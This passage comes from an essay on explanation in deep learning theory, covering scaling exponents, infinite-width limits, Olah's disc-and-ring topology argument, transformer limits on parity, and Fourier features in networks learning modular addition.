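where D is the number of examples and α is the scaling exponent. If α is 0.1, doubling the data cuts this part of the loss by about 7%.

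Yasaman Bahri and colleagues are among those who trace the exponent to the structure of the data. The idea is easiest to see if examples are points in space. A photograph has many pixels, but natural photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixels could. Let d be that smaller number, the dimension of the data. If D examples fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that gives new points roughly the same answer as their nearest example makes an error in proportion to that distance. Its average squared error then shrinks as

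D^(−2/d)

Halving this error takes twice as much data if d is 2, but 32 times as much if d is 10. The argument uses almost no facts about the network, which would explain why different networks trained on the same data could have similar exponents. But the exponent also depends on how the network fills the gaps between examples. If it follows the slope between them instead of copying the nearest answer, its error is proportional to the square of the distance, and the exponent doubles to 4/d.

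Words do not fill space like this, and in 2026 Cagnetta and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts from the statistics of text. The link between two words gets weaker as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^(−β). In a text of D words, chance alone produces apparent links with a strength of about 1/√D. A network can learn a real link only if it is stronger than that, so the longest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next word easier to predict. If the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), then

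loss above its minimum ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For instance, if β were 1 and γ were 0.5, the exponent would be 0.25, and halving this part of the loss would take 16 times as much text. A researcher can measure β and γ in the text before training any network, so the explanation gives a prediction that could turn out wrong.

That matters because several theories predict some power law. Others attribute the power law to how networks pack many features into few units, or to tasks made up of many skills, some much more common than others. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponent in advance a decisive test. They cite Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress, but say no theory can yet do this reliably across realistic settings. They add that the exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training method.

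### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think results like these will grow into a theory they call learning mechanics. It would predict large-scale facts about training, in the way that physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear ones.
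2. Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
3. Simple laws, such as scaling laws, relate large-scale measurements to one another.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of training settings, such as the step size, from the rest of the process.
5. Networks with different designs, data and tasks often share the same behavior.

Another simple law concerns the sharpness of the loss landscape, which measures how strongly the loss curves upward in its most curved direction. The one-weight network from earlier, which has to turn 2 into 6, has a constant sharpness of 8. With a step size of η = 0.25, its weight alternates forever between 1 and 5. With a smaller step size of η = 0.05, it moves steadily from 1 toward 3, and with any step size above 0.25, the jumps grow. The boundary between converging and diverging is where the sharpness equals 2/η.

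When researchers train typical networks on all their examples at once, the sharpness rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there while the loss continues to fall. Theorists have found that training does not go wrong at this boundary because the weights start to swing back and forth, and the swings push the network toward flatter parts of the landscape. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

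The fourth line of evidence has already proved useful. In ordinary wide networks, the best step size changes with width, so engineers would have to search for it again at each new width. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can now find it with a small network and use it for a large one.

Research on universality is the line of research closest to Batterman and Rice's work. In one case, image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues also describe evidence that vision and language networks come to represent things more similarly as they improve, although they note recent work in which this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. By Batterman and Rice's standard, findings like these mostly need explaining. Simon and colleagues similarly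 say that universal behavior suggests a simple explanation may exist.

They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that detect a dog or copy a name, and nobody can easily write down an equation for what a dog looks like. A mathematical theory of training would reveal little about such meanings, but it could help test assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that only a few features are active at a time. It could also explain why certain mechanisms form. In return, interpretability gives theorists phenomena to explain, such as networks that master arithmetic long after memorizing their training examples.

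Skeptics point out that decades of work have not produced a general theory, and that the networks theorists understand are much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that experiments are now much easier and that partial theories, like the one about step sizes, already help with large models. They agree with critics that the field needs a theory of data, but think it also needs a theory of learning. The need for a theory of data seems to be the most serious difficulty, because derivations of scaling exponents depend on the data at least as much as on the network, and nobody has a general mathematical description of natural images or text.

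Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down for many small or handmade networks, which would probably include the counting network.

### What infinite width gets wrong

Theorists who study very wide networks often assume infinitely many units, which no real network has. This idealization may be harmless, just as equations for infinitely many particles work well for a finite amount of air. But theorists also have to choose how the weights shrink as the width grows, and different choices give networks that learn in different ways.

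Suppose a network's output is the sum of n weights, each multiplied by the activity of one of n middle units, where each activity is about 1 or −1. To keep the sum from growing too large as n increases, theorists can divide it by √n. If n is 10,000, they divide by 100, so raising the output by 1 means raising the sum by 100, and each weight only has to change by 0.01. As the width approaches infinity, the change in each weight approaches zero, even though the output changes as much as the task requires. The changes to weights in earlier layers also approach zero, so in the limit the middle units respond to each input as they did before training.

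Theorists call this lazy training. The output then depends almost linearly on the changes in the weights, which makes the mathematics much easier and lets theorists predict how well the network will do on new data. But a lazy network does not learn features, so its middle units never become edge or curve detectors unless they started that way. Simon and colleagues say that lazy theories often overestimate how much data real networks need, because real networks adapt their features to the task.

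If theorists divide the sum by n instead, each weight in the example has to change by 1, however wide the network is. Training then changes what the middle units respond to even at infinite width. This is called rich training, and it usually describes how networks learn from scratch better than lazy training does. But recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished language model a little further on a new task, is nearly lazy.

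The difference also appears in small networks. In an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, a student network with 200 middle units learned to imitate a teacher with three. When the researchers multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's weights. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. This multiplier, which does not depend on the network's size, determined whether the student learned the teacher's features.

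Another problem is that a network with unlimited width and a fixed set of examples can fit them all perfectly, so its loss can't show how the performance of real networks improves with size. To study that, theorists have to let the width and the amount of data grow together, and the result can depend on the ratio between them. Depth raises a similar problem, because the two standard ways to take a network to infinite depth lead to different solutions, and researchers don't yet know which is more relevant to practice.

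Many theorists assume that a finite network is just a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit they could not get any other way. Even the successful theory of step sizes only describes the infinite limit, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths engineers use.

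### Whether these explanations are causal

Someone who thinks that only causes explain can accept minimal models. Strevens holds that idealized models distort only causal factors that "do not matter to the explanatory target". On his view, the lattice gas offers an ordinary causal explanation that leaves out irrelevant causes. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* objects that many idealized models distort a system as a whole, so nobody can neatly separate the accurate parts from the harmless distortions. It argues that universality justifies using these models.

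Infinite width is a difficult case for both sides. The assumption can remove feature learning altogether, depending on how the weights shrink as width grows, so it isn't automatically a harmless distortion. Universality doesn't determine which limit to use, because many details become irrelevant in both lazy and rich training. To find out which limit describes real networks, researchers have to ask a causal question about how those networks train.

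The explanation of the S-shaped learning curve seems causal. It describes how each weight affects the growth of the other, and researchers can test it by changing the strength of the pattern or removing a layer. The calculus adds up the effects of many causes, as it does in Lange's example of the charged line. Simon and colleagues compare the gradients, which change the weights, to forces.

However, the equation for u also describes a population of bacteria that grows until it runs out of food. This shared equation explains why the two curves have the same shape even though weights and bacteria have almost nothing in common. In each case, growth is proportional both to what is already there and to the room that remains. But that pattern of growth is itself a fact about causes. The mathematics explains why anything that grows this way follows an S-shaped curve, but explaining why a two-layer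 network follows one requires the causal account.

The perceptron threshold is a much better candidate for a non-causal explanation. The calculation counts the students that fit the examples and does not involve training, so its result applies to every learning method. Below the threshold, no method can reliably identify the teacher from the examples, because exponentially many other students fit them equally well. Adding examples would solve the problem, just as adding a strawberry would have helped the mother, but Lange can accept that the number of examples and the number of strawberries are causes.

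Unlike the result about the strawberries, the threshold holds only for typical examples. If all the examples were the same, the student would learn almost nothing, even with two examples per weight. So the mathematics makes the jump overwhelmingly likely in a large network, but it does not make any particular student's success or failure necessary. Lange's account relies on necessity, so it fits the theorem about typical examples better than it fits a single run.

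The failure of approximate message passing between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight needs another type of explanation. In that range, the examples almost always uniquely determine the teacher, so counting the remaining students cannot explain why the algorithm does not find it. The explanation has to describe how the algorithm revises its estimates and where it gets stuck.

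## Tasks an architecture cannot do or can hardly learn

Lange's account looks strongest for tasks that no setting of a network's weights can perform. It applies less easily to tasks for which suitable weights exist but training rarely finds them.

### A disc inside a ring

In the blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), Chris Olah considers a network that receives the two coordinates of a point in a plane and has to decide which of two classes the point belongs to. One class is a disc of radius 1/3, and the other is a ring around it, between distances 2/3 and 1 from the disc's center. Olah claims that no network can classify every point correctly unless one of its layers has at least three units, however many layers it has.

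The two outputs of a two-unit layer can be plotted as a point, so the layer moves the points of the plane around. The output unit then draws a straight line and assigns one class to each side. Olah's units put their sums through tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that always rises. As long as the weights do not flatten the plane onto a line, the layer's transformation is continuous and so is its inverse. The layer can stretch and bend the plane but can't tear or fold it, so the disc stays inside the ring. No straight line can separate them, because each side of a line stretches to infinity, and any path from the disc to infinity has to cross the ring.

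If the weights flatten the plane, some points of the disc land on points of the ring, because every line through the disc also passes through the ring. Later layers cannot separate these points.

A third unit makes the task possible. For example, suppose each unit measures how far a point lies from the center in one of three directions 120 degrees apart, with negative distances replaced by zero. For a point at distance r from the center, the three outputs add up to between 0.87r and r. The total is at most 0.33 in the disc and at least 0.58 in the ring, so a cutoff of 0.45 classifies every point correctly.

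The two-unit network's failure fits Lange's account about as well as his strawberry example does. The number and type of units are part of the question, and given those, the failure follows from topology. More training data, different initial weights or a smaller learning rate would not have prevented it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof only works for units that never fold the plane. If each unit took the absolute value of its sum, two would be enough to separate the disc from the ring, because |x₁| + |x₂| is at most 0.47 in the disc and at least 0.67 in the ring.

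ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, flatten parts of the plane without folding it, so Olah leaves them out of his proof. His result still holds for them. If a network with two ReLU units per layer could separate the center of the disc from a circle inside the ring, its outputs for the center and the circle would differ by at least some fixed amount. We could then remove the flattening by making every unit pass on a tiny fraction of each negative sum instead of zero, and by slightly adjusting any weights that flatten the plane. If these changes were small enough, the network would still separate the center from the circle. But it would no longer flatten anything, and Olah's argument shows that such a network cannot separate them.

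However, *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (2024) reports that ReLU networks can change the topology of their data exactly where they flatten it into fewer dimensions than its shape needs. A ring needs two dimensions, so a layer can alter it by squashing part of it onto a line. But a network with two units per layer can never separate the disc from the ring this way.

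The theorem also applies only to perfect classification. The two-unit network that Olah trained classified about 80% of the points correctly, and he suspects that a narrow network could get arbitrarily close to 100% by stretching the tangled parts very thin. Topology explains why the network had to get some points wrong, but not why it got about a fifth of them wrong. Olah attributes that to training settling in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves.

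### Enough units do not guarantee success

Rabiza uses a simpler version of the example, in which one class lies in the middle of a line and the other on both sides of it. A network with one hidden unit per layer cannot separate the classes, but one with two can. He presents this as an explanation that meets Kostić's four conditions, with the number of hidden units as the topological property. For the third condition, he says that a network with two or more hidden units would have classified the data correctly.

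The proof does not support that claim. With two hidden units, some setting of the weights works, but training may not find it. For instance, if the hidden units are ReLUs and each starts with a negative sum for every data point, small changes to their weights do not affect the output. Gradient descent then leaves those weights unchanged, and the network gives the same answer for every point, however long it trains. Rabiza adds that other things must be equal, but if those include successful training, success depends on the training as well as on the number of units.

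A better fact to explain would be that every attempt with one unit fails. This fact does depend on the number of units, because some attempts with two units would succeed, as Olah's did.

Rabiza also overgeneralizes when he says that a network cannot classify n-dimensional data without n + 1 units in a hidden layer. A single unit can separate two side-by-side discs in a plane with a straight line. The rule holds only when the classes are arranged in a way that stretching and bending cannot undo, such as one class enclosing the other or two linked rings. Olah thinks it unlikely that pictures of cats completely surround pictures of dogs, although he finds other tangles more plausible.

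### Parity and the limits of averaging

The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. The counting network and the difference network both do this for two bits, and for any fixed length, a large enough network can do it. It is harder to establish whether a transformer can do it for inputs of every length with the same weights.

A transformer processes all the items in its input in parallel, each at its own position. In every layer, each position collects information from the others through attention, which takes a weighted average. If a position attends equally to 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.001, but it always changes the parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

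In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that no transformer computes parity at every length under either of two simplified models of attention. In the first, attention picks out a single position instead of averaging. Fixing the right input bits then makes the output depend on only a few of the others, whereas parity depends on all of them. The second uses ordinary averaging but assumes that the transformer responds smoothly to small changes. Flipping one of n bits then changes the output by at most a constant divided by n, so the outputs for inputs with an odd or even number of 1s become almost the same as n grows.

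Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the smoothness argument applies just as well to reporting the first bit of the input, which transformers learn easily. So the argument can't explain why parity is harder for them.

### A transformer that computes parity

David Chiang and Peter Cholak got around the limit in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) by constructing a two-layer transformer that computes parity. It uses layer norm, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position to have a fixed spread. When those numbers are very close together, rescaling greatly magnifies their differences, so Hahn's smoothness assumption fails. The transformer also labels the i-th of n positions with i/n, whereas position labels in ordinary transformers do not depend on input length.

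Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, avoid both layer norm and length-dependent labels, but use four layers. Their transformer concentrates attention on the position whose number equals the number of ones. If the input contains five ones, attention goes to position 5, and the transformer only has to read off that 5 is odd. To make attention this precise, the labels include the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. Hahn's bound doesn't apply because it requires labels of limited size.

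Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer is never enough to compute parity for inputs of every length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs of a given length. A single layer's answer depends only on whether a fixed number of simple polynomials in the bits are positive, negative or zero, so by a known theorem its average sensitivity can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the length. The average sensitivity of parity equals the length, since flipping any bit changes the answer.

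For inputs of 101 bits, three tasks compare as follows.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Inputs for which no single flip changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 | none |
| Report whether most bits are ones | 8 | 84% |
| Report whether the number of ones is odd | 101 | none |

The one-layer result also fits Lange's account well, because it covers every possible setting of the weights. For transformers with two or more layers, the constructions show that suitable weights exist, so their difficulty with parity must have a different explanation.

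### Solutions that a slight change destroys

Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty by what happens near a solution. They imagine changing all the weights of a transformer slightly in a random direction and measuring the average squared change in its output. For a transformer that always answers +1 or −1 and is wide compared with its depth, they prove that on very long inputs

average squared change ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

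The small term shrinks as the transformer gets wider. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, the change that would result if every answer of +1 or −1 became 0. This holds no matter how small the change in the weights is, provided the inputs are long enough. For the majority task in the table, the right-hand side falls toward zero, so the theorem does not imply this fragility.

The fragility comes from the magnification that makes parity possible. Suppose flipping one of 1,000 bits makes a difference of 0.001, and layer norm divides it by a spread of 0.001, giving a difference of 1. If a slight change in the weights raises the spread to 0.05, the difference shrinks to 0.02. Very large weights can supply some of the magnification instead, but for parity either the weights or layer norm's magnification must keep growing as the input gets longer.

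Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, using a separate network for each length from 4 to 30 bits. They kept only the runs that learned the task. The loss landscape around the parity solutions became steadily steeper as the inputs got longer. The landscape for the other tasks was orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. In successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss suddenly dropped to nearly zero just as the landscape became much steeper.

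These runs also show that transformers can learn parity for short inputs. The theorem helps explain why a transformer trained on short inputs usually fails on longer ones. Weights that are almost right can work for 20-bit inputs, but any error in them matters once the inputs are long enough.

### Weights that random starts almost never hit

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, at every sufficiently large input length, some inputs for which no single bit flip changes the answer. Parity has no such inputs, since flipping any bit changes it. The weights that compute parity at every length, with a fixed gap between the outputs for yes and no, therefore occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, and random initialization almost surely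 misses them.

Only about 63% of all possible yes-or-no functions on long bit strings have at least one such input, so how common these functions are does not fully explain this bias.

Zero volume does not prevent learning, although Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable". The one-weight network almost surely starts away from its only perfect weight, 3, but training brings it steadily closer. A weight of 2.999 is good enough for an input of 2, although the output would be off by 1,000 for an input of a million. The first-bit task also has zero volume under the theorem, but the same researchers found that transformers reliably learn it at moderate lengths.

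To connect their theorem with training, Kövér and colleagues argue that if training worked like Bayesian updating from the random starting weights, it could never give probability to a region of zero volume. They acknowledge that training does not work exactly this way. They also found that the preference for insensitive functions persisted in trained transformers, and that transformers trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivity.

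Kövér and colleagues' strictest result is even less specific to parity. In practice, layer norm adds a small constant to the spread so that it never divides by zero. They prove that, with this constant, every transformer of the type they study fails at every task whose answer depends on the input, including majority and parity, once the inputs are long enough. This illustrates Saatsi's complaint that necessary results are easy to find, because a limit on every task can't explain why transformers learn some tasks and not others. Average sensitivity is a better explanation because it distinguishes parity from the two tasks that transformers learn well.

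### Why writing out the steps helps

Transformers learn parity much more easily when they can write down intermediate answers. For each bit of the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the transformer writes 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so every step is the same two-bit task that the counting network performs. The result of a step is therefore sensitive to at most two bits, however long the input is.

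Hahn and Rofin prove more generally that when a transformer writes out the successive states of any finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states), the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit, so their lower bound on fragility disappears. When they trained a transformer to compute parity this way, the loss landscape around its solution stayed fairly flat even for inputs of around 300 bits.

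The transformer still has a fixed number of layers, but it now uses them more times as the input grows. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, get a similar benefit without writing anything down, because they keep the running answer inside the network. In earlier experiments, they learned parity easily and still got it right on longer inputs.

The zero-volume theorem probably still applies when a model writes out its steps, because it also covers the parity of any two chosen bits in a long input. This is another reason to think that fragility, rather than zero volume, explains the practical difficulty.

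### From impossible to rarely reached

No weights would make a two-unit network succeed on the disc and the ring. Chiang and Cholak, however, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, but they could not reach such a solution by training. The transformer's design allowed both success and failure, so it cannot be the whole explanation of why training failed.

The explanation still needs a reason why gradient descent does not reach or stay near such weights. A possible reason is that plain gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the sharpness around a parity solution grows without limit as the inputs get longer. For any fixed step size, there should then be an input length at which training would leave the solution even if it started almost exactly there. This explanation combines a mathematical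 fact about every parity solution with a causal fact about how training changes the weights.

Even this would not show why training fails to get close to a solution. Hahn and Rofin stress that their theorems describe the loss landscape, not the path that training takes across it. Their theorems also concern very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. In most language models, each position can attend only to earlier ones.

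## Symmetry as the reason networks compute with sines and cosines

Finding the parity of a string of bits means adding the bits modulo 2, so it is a case of modular addition. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so 10 + 5 = 3. Small transformers can learn to add two numbers this way without mistakes, and many do it by turning the numbers into angles, though nobody designed them to. The usual explanation is that modular addition has a symmetry, and that sines and cosines are the natural way to describe anything with that symmetry.

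### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers then worked out its method from its weights:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine.
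2. The network adds the two angles using identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The network gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the true sum, because the angle in the cosine is then zero or a whole number of turns. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 5 have angles of 300° and 150°. These add to 450°, which is equivalent to 90°, the angle for 3. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score cos 30°, or about 0.87.

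The second step requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because the weights in its average depend on both a and b.

With 113 numbers, any single frequency puts some wrong answer only 1/113 of a turn from the right one, so the wrong answer's score is lower by just 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. For k = 14, that wrong answer is 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. Other frequencies put the same two answers far apart. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the scores would be as follows.

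| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

An answer that is off by 16 is the closest competitor, and it now trails by 2.41.

### Removing frequencies

The five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To test whether the network depended on them, Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured its loss. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

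| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the hidden units pass on | 5.27 |

Removing the five frequencies made the network worse than guessing, but removing everything else improved it, so the other activity was mostly noise. This is about as complete as a causal explanation of a trained network gets, but it doesn't explain why training produced this method.

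### Memorizing first and generalizing later

The training examples covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through these examples, the network had memorized their answers but still did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

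Nanda and colleagues found gradual changes beneath the seemingly sudden jump in accuracy. During training, they repeatedly tested the network with only the five frequencies left in its scores to measure how well the wave method already worked. They also tested it on the training examples with those frequencies removed to measure how much it still relied on memorized answers. After the memorization phase, the wave method formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The memorized answers then faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and without their interference, accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

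The cause seems to be weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both methods fit the training examples, but the wave method uses smaller weights. With less weight decay, the network took much longer to generalize, and without weight decay or a similar penalty it did not generalize at all. With enough training examples, the delay disappeared. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reported the same delay in networks that add three, four or five numbers.

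Weight decay explains why the network gave up memorizing, but there might be many other ways to add with small weights.

### Why shifts lead to waves

The symmetry argument begins with the fact that raising one of the numbers by s raises the answer by s too:

(a + s) + b = (a + b) + s

Shifting the numbers around the circle therefore leaves the addition table as it was. Now suppose that some part of a network respects this symmetry. Let M be a linear map that turns a list of 113 numbers into another such list, and let S move every entry of a list one place along, with the last entry going to the front. M respects the symmetry if it doesn't matter whether the shift comes before or after it:

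MS = SM

A wave that is shifted is still a wave of the same frequency and only starts at a different point. This is easiest to write with complex numbers, which combine a cosine and a sine. The wave vₖ has the value e^(2πikx/113) at position x, and shifting it multiplies it by a constant zₖ, which is different for every frequency. It follows that

S(Mvₖ) = M(Svₖ) = zₖ(Mvₖ)

A shift therefore also multiplies Mvₖ by zₖ. Only multiples of vₖ have that property, so Mvₖ = λₖvₖ for some number λₖ. M can make a wave stronger or weaker and move it along, but it can't change its frequency. This means M is diagonal in the Fourier basis, the set of all these waves.

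The result must hold for any map that respects shifts, but the design of Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not make its parts respect them. Engineers build such a symmetry into convolutional networks, which process every part of an image in the same way. The transformer started from random weights and trained on an incomplete addition table, neither of which is symmetric.

### A correct network without waves

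The symmetry of the task does not force a network to use sines and cosines. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that adds perfectly by looking up every answer. It has two hidden units for each pair of numbers. For the pair (3, 4), let A be 1 if the first number is 3 and otherwise 0, and B be 1 if the second number is 4 and otherwise 0. One unit computes (A + B)² and the other (A − B)². A quarter of their difference is AB, which is 1 when the input is (3, 4) and 0 for every other pair. The network adds this amount to the score for the answer 7.

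For numbers modulo 113, the lookup network needs 25,538 hidden units. Each of its lists of weights has only one nonzero entry, so it contains every frequency in equal amounts.

An explanation of the waves has to include a reason for training to favor networks that use them, since networks with and without them are both possible. No such reason is needed to explain why a two-unit network cannot separate a disc from a ring around it, because the network's design makes that failure necessary.

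### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues propose that training favors networks with a large margin. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all pairs of numbers, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. Larger weights would widen every gap without changing any answers, so margins must be compared between networks whose weights have the same total size.

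Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds one weight for a and one for b, squares the sum and multiplies it by a weight for each possible answer c:

(uₐ + v_b)² × w_c

The square contains the product 2uₐv_b, which the trigonometric identities require. Suppose the numbers wrap at a prime p, the network trains on the whole addition table, and it has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. Then in every network with the largest possible margin, each active unit's three lists of weights are all waves of one frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

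The proof works as follows:

1. The smallest gap cannot be larger than the average gap over all pairs of numbers and all wrong answers.
2. The average gap is the sum of a contribution from each unit. Averaging over the whole addition table cancels any product of different frequencies, so a unit contributes only through frequencies that its three lists of weights share. The symmetry of the task enters the proof at this step.
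3. A unit of a given size contributes most if it puts everything into one frequency. If it divides its strength evenly between two frequencies, its contribution falls to 71% of the maximum, and if it spreads it over all 56 frequencies available modulo 113, to 13%.
4. If the network uses all the frequencies equally, every wrong answer trails by the same amount. The smallest gap then equals the average gap, so no network can do better.

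The fourth step depends on a neat fact about cosines. For any wrong answer modulo 113, the 56 waves add up to exactly −0.5.

| Frequencies used | Score of the right answer | Highest score of a wrong answer | Gap per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 1.009 |

Comparing the gap per frequency is fair because Morwani and colleagues measure the size of the weights by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding up the results. A unit's output also grows with the cube of that length, so dividing a fixed total among more units does not reduce their combined output.

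As with the honeycombs, the mathematics is only part of the explanation. Algebra shows that single-frequency units give the largest margin, but explaining why networks end up with a large margin requires a fact about training. By Lange's standard, there is a distinctively mathematical explanation only for why the networks with the largest margin use waves. The explanation for why trained networks use waves also includes causes, such as the penalty on large weights.

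Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues (2019), which implies that as the penalty on large weights shrinks toward zero, the margin of the weights that minimize loss plus penalty approaches the largest possible. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights, so the link to training is incomplete. In an experiment with numbers modulo 71 and 500 hidden units, gradient descent came close to the predicted margin, and almost every unit used a single frequency. When Morwani and colleagues switched to ReLU units and a more common penalty, which the theorem does not cover, the strongest frequency still made up around 90% of most units' strength.

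However, the theorem predicts that every frequency appears, while Nanda and colleagues found only three to five out of 56 in the transformers that inspired the theorem. A lack of hidden units probably wasn't the reason, because their transformer had 512 and the theorem requires only 448. ReLU units probably weren't the reason either, because Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network used all its frequencies about equally. The theorem therefore explains well why each unit uses only one frequency, but it doesn't explain how many frequencies a transformer uses.

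### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks that place numbers on a circle can still add them in different ways. They gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds the two numbers' angles. Another method, which they called the "pizza", averages the two numbers' positions instead.

On a twelve-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints are on the line that runs from 2 to 8 through the center. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The lines cut the circle into slices like those of a pizza. This method needs absolute values rather than products, and ReLU units can easily compute those.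 It gives the answer c a score of about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the center, and the method can't distinguish their sum from that of 2 and 8. Zhong and colleagues' networks added modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many pairs come close. A pizza network restricted to one of its circles got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, whereas a clock network with three circles got them all right.

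The extra factor also breaks part of the symmetry. In the task, raising a and c by the same amount does not change whether c is the correct answer. It does not change the score in the clock method either, but it does in the pizza method, because a − b changes. The network's answers still respect the symmetry.

To find out what determines which method a network uses, Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly attention could depend on the input numbers. Networks tended to use the clock method when attention was at full strength and the pizza method when it was fixed at a constant. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock method. The task's symmetry was the same in every case, so the choice of method has a causal explanation in the network's design.

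Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly passed the researchers' test for circular representations, and in networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test was strict and could miss a network that used several circles of similar strength, because the statistical method behind it may mix them together. Even so, these results are a serious problem for the claim that symmetry makes every successful network compute with sines and cosines.

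The precision of the weights seems to matter much less. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers with weights limited to two or three values tended to learn similar methods based on sines and cosines.

### Other symmetries

If symmetry explains the waves, a task with a different symmetry should produce different features. Modular multiplication is an easy test. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them is the same as adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3, starting with the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 3 is the first power and 2 is the second, their product is the third power, 6.

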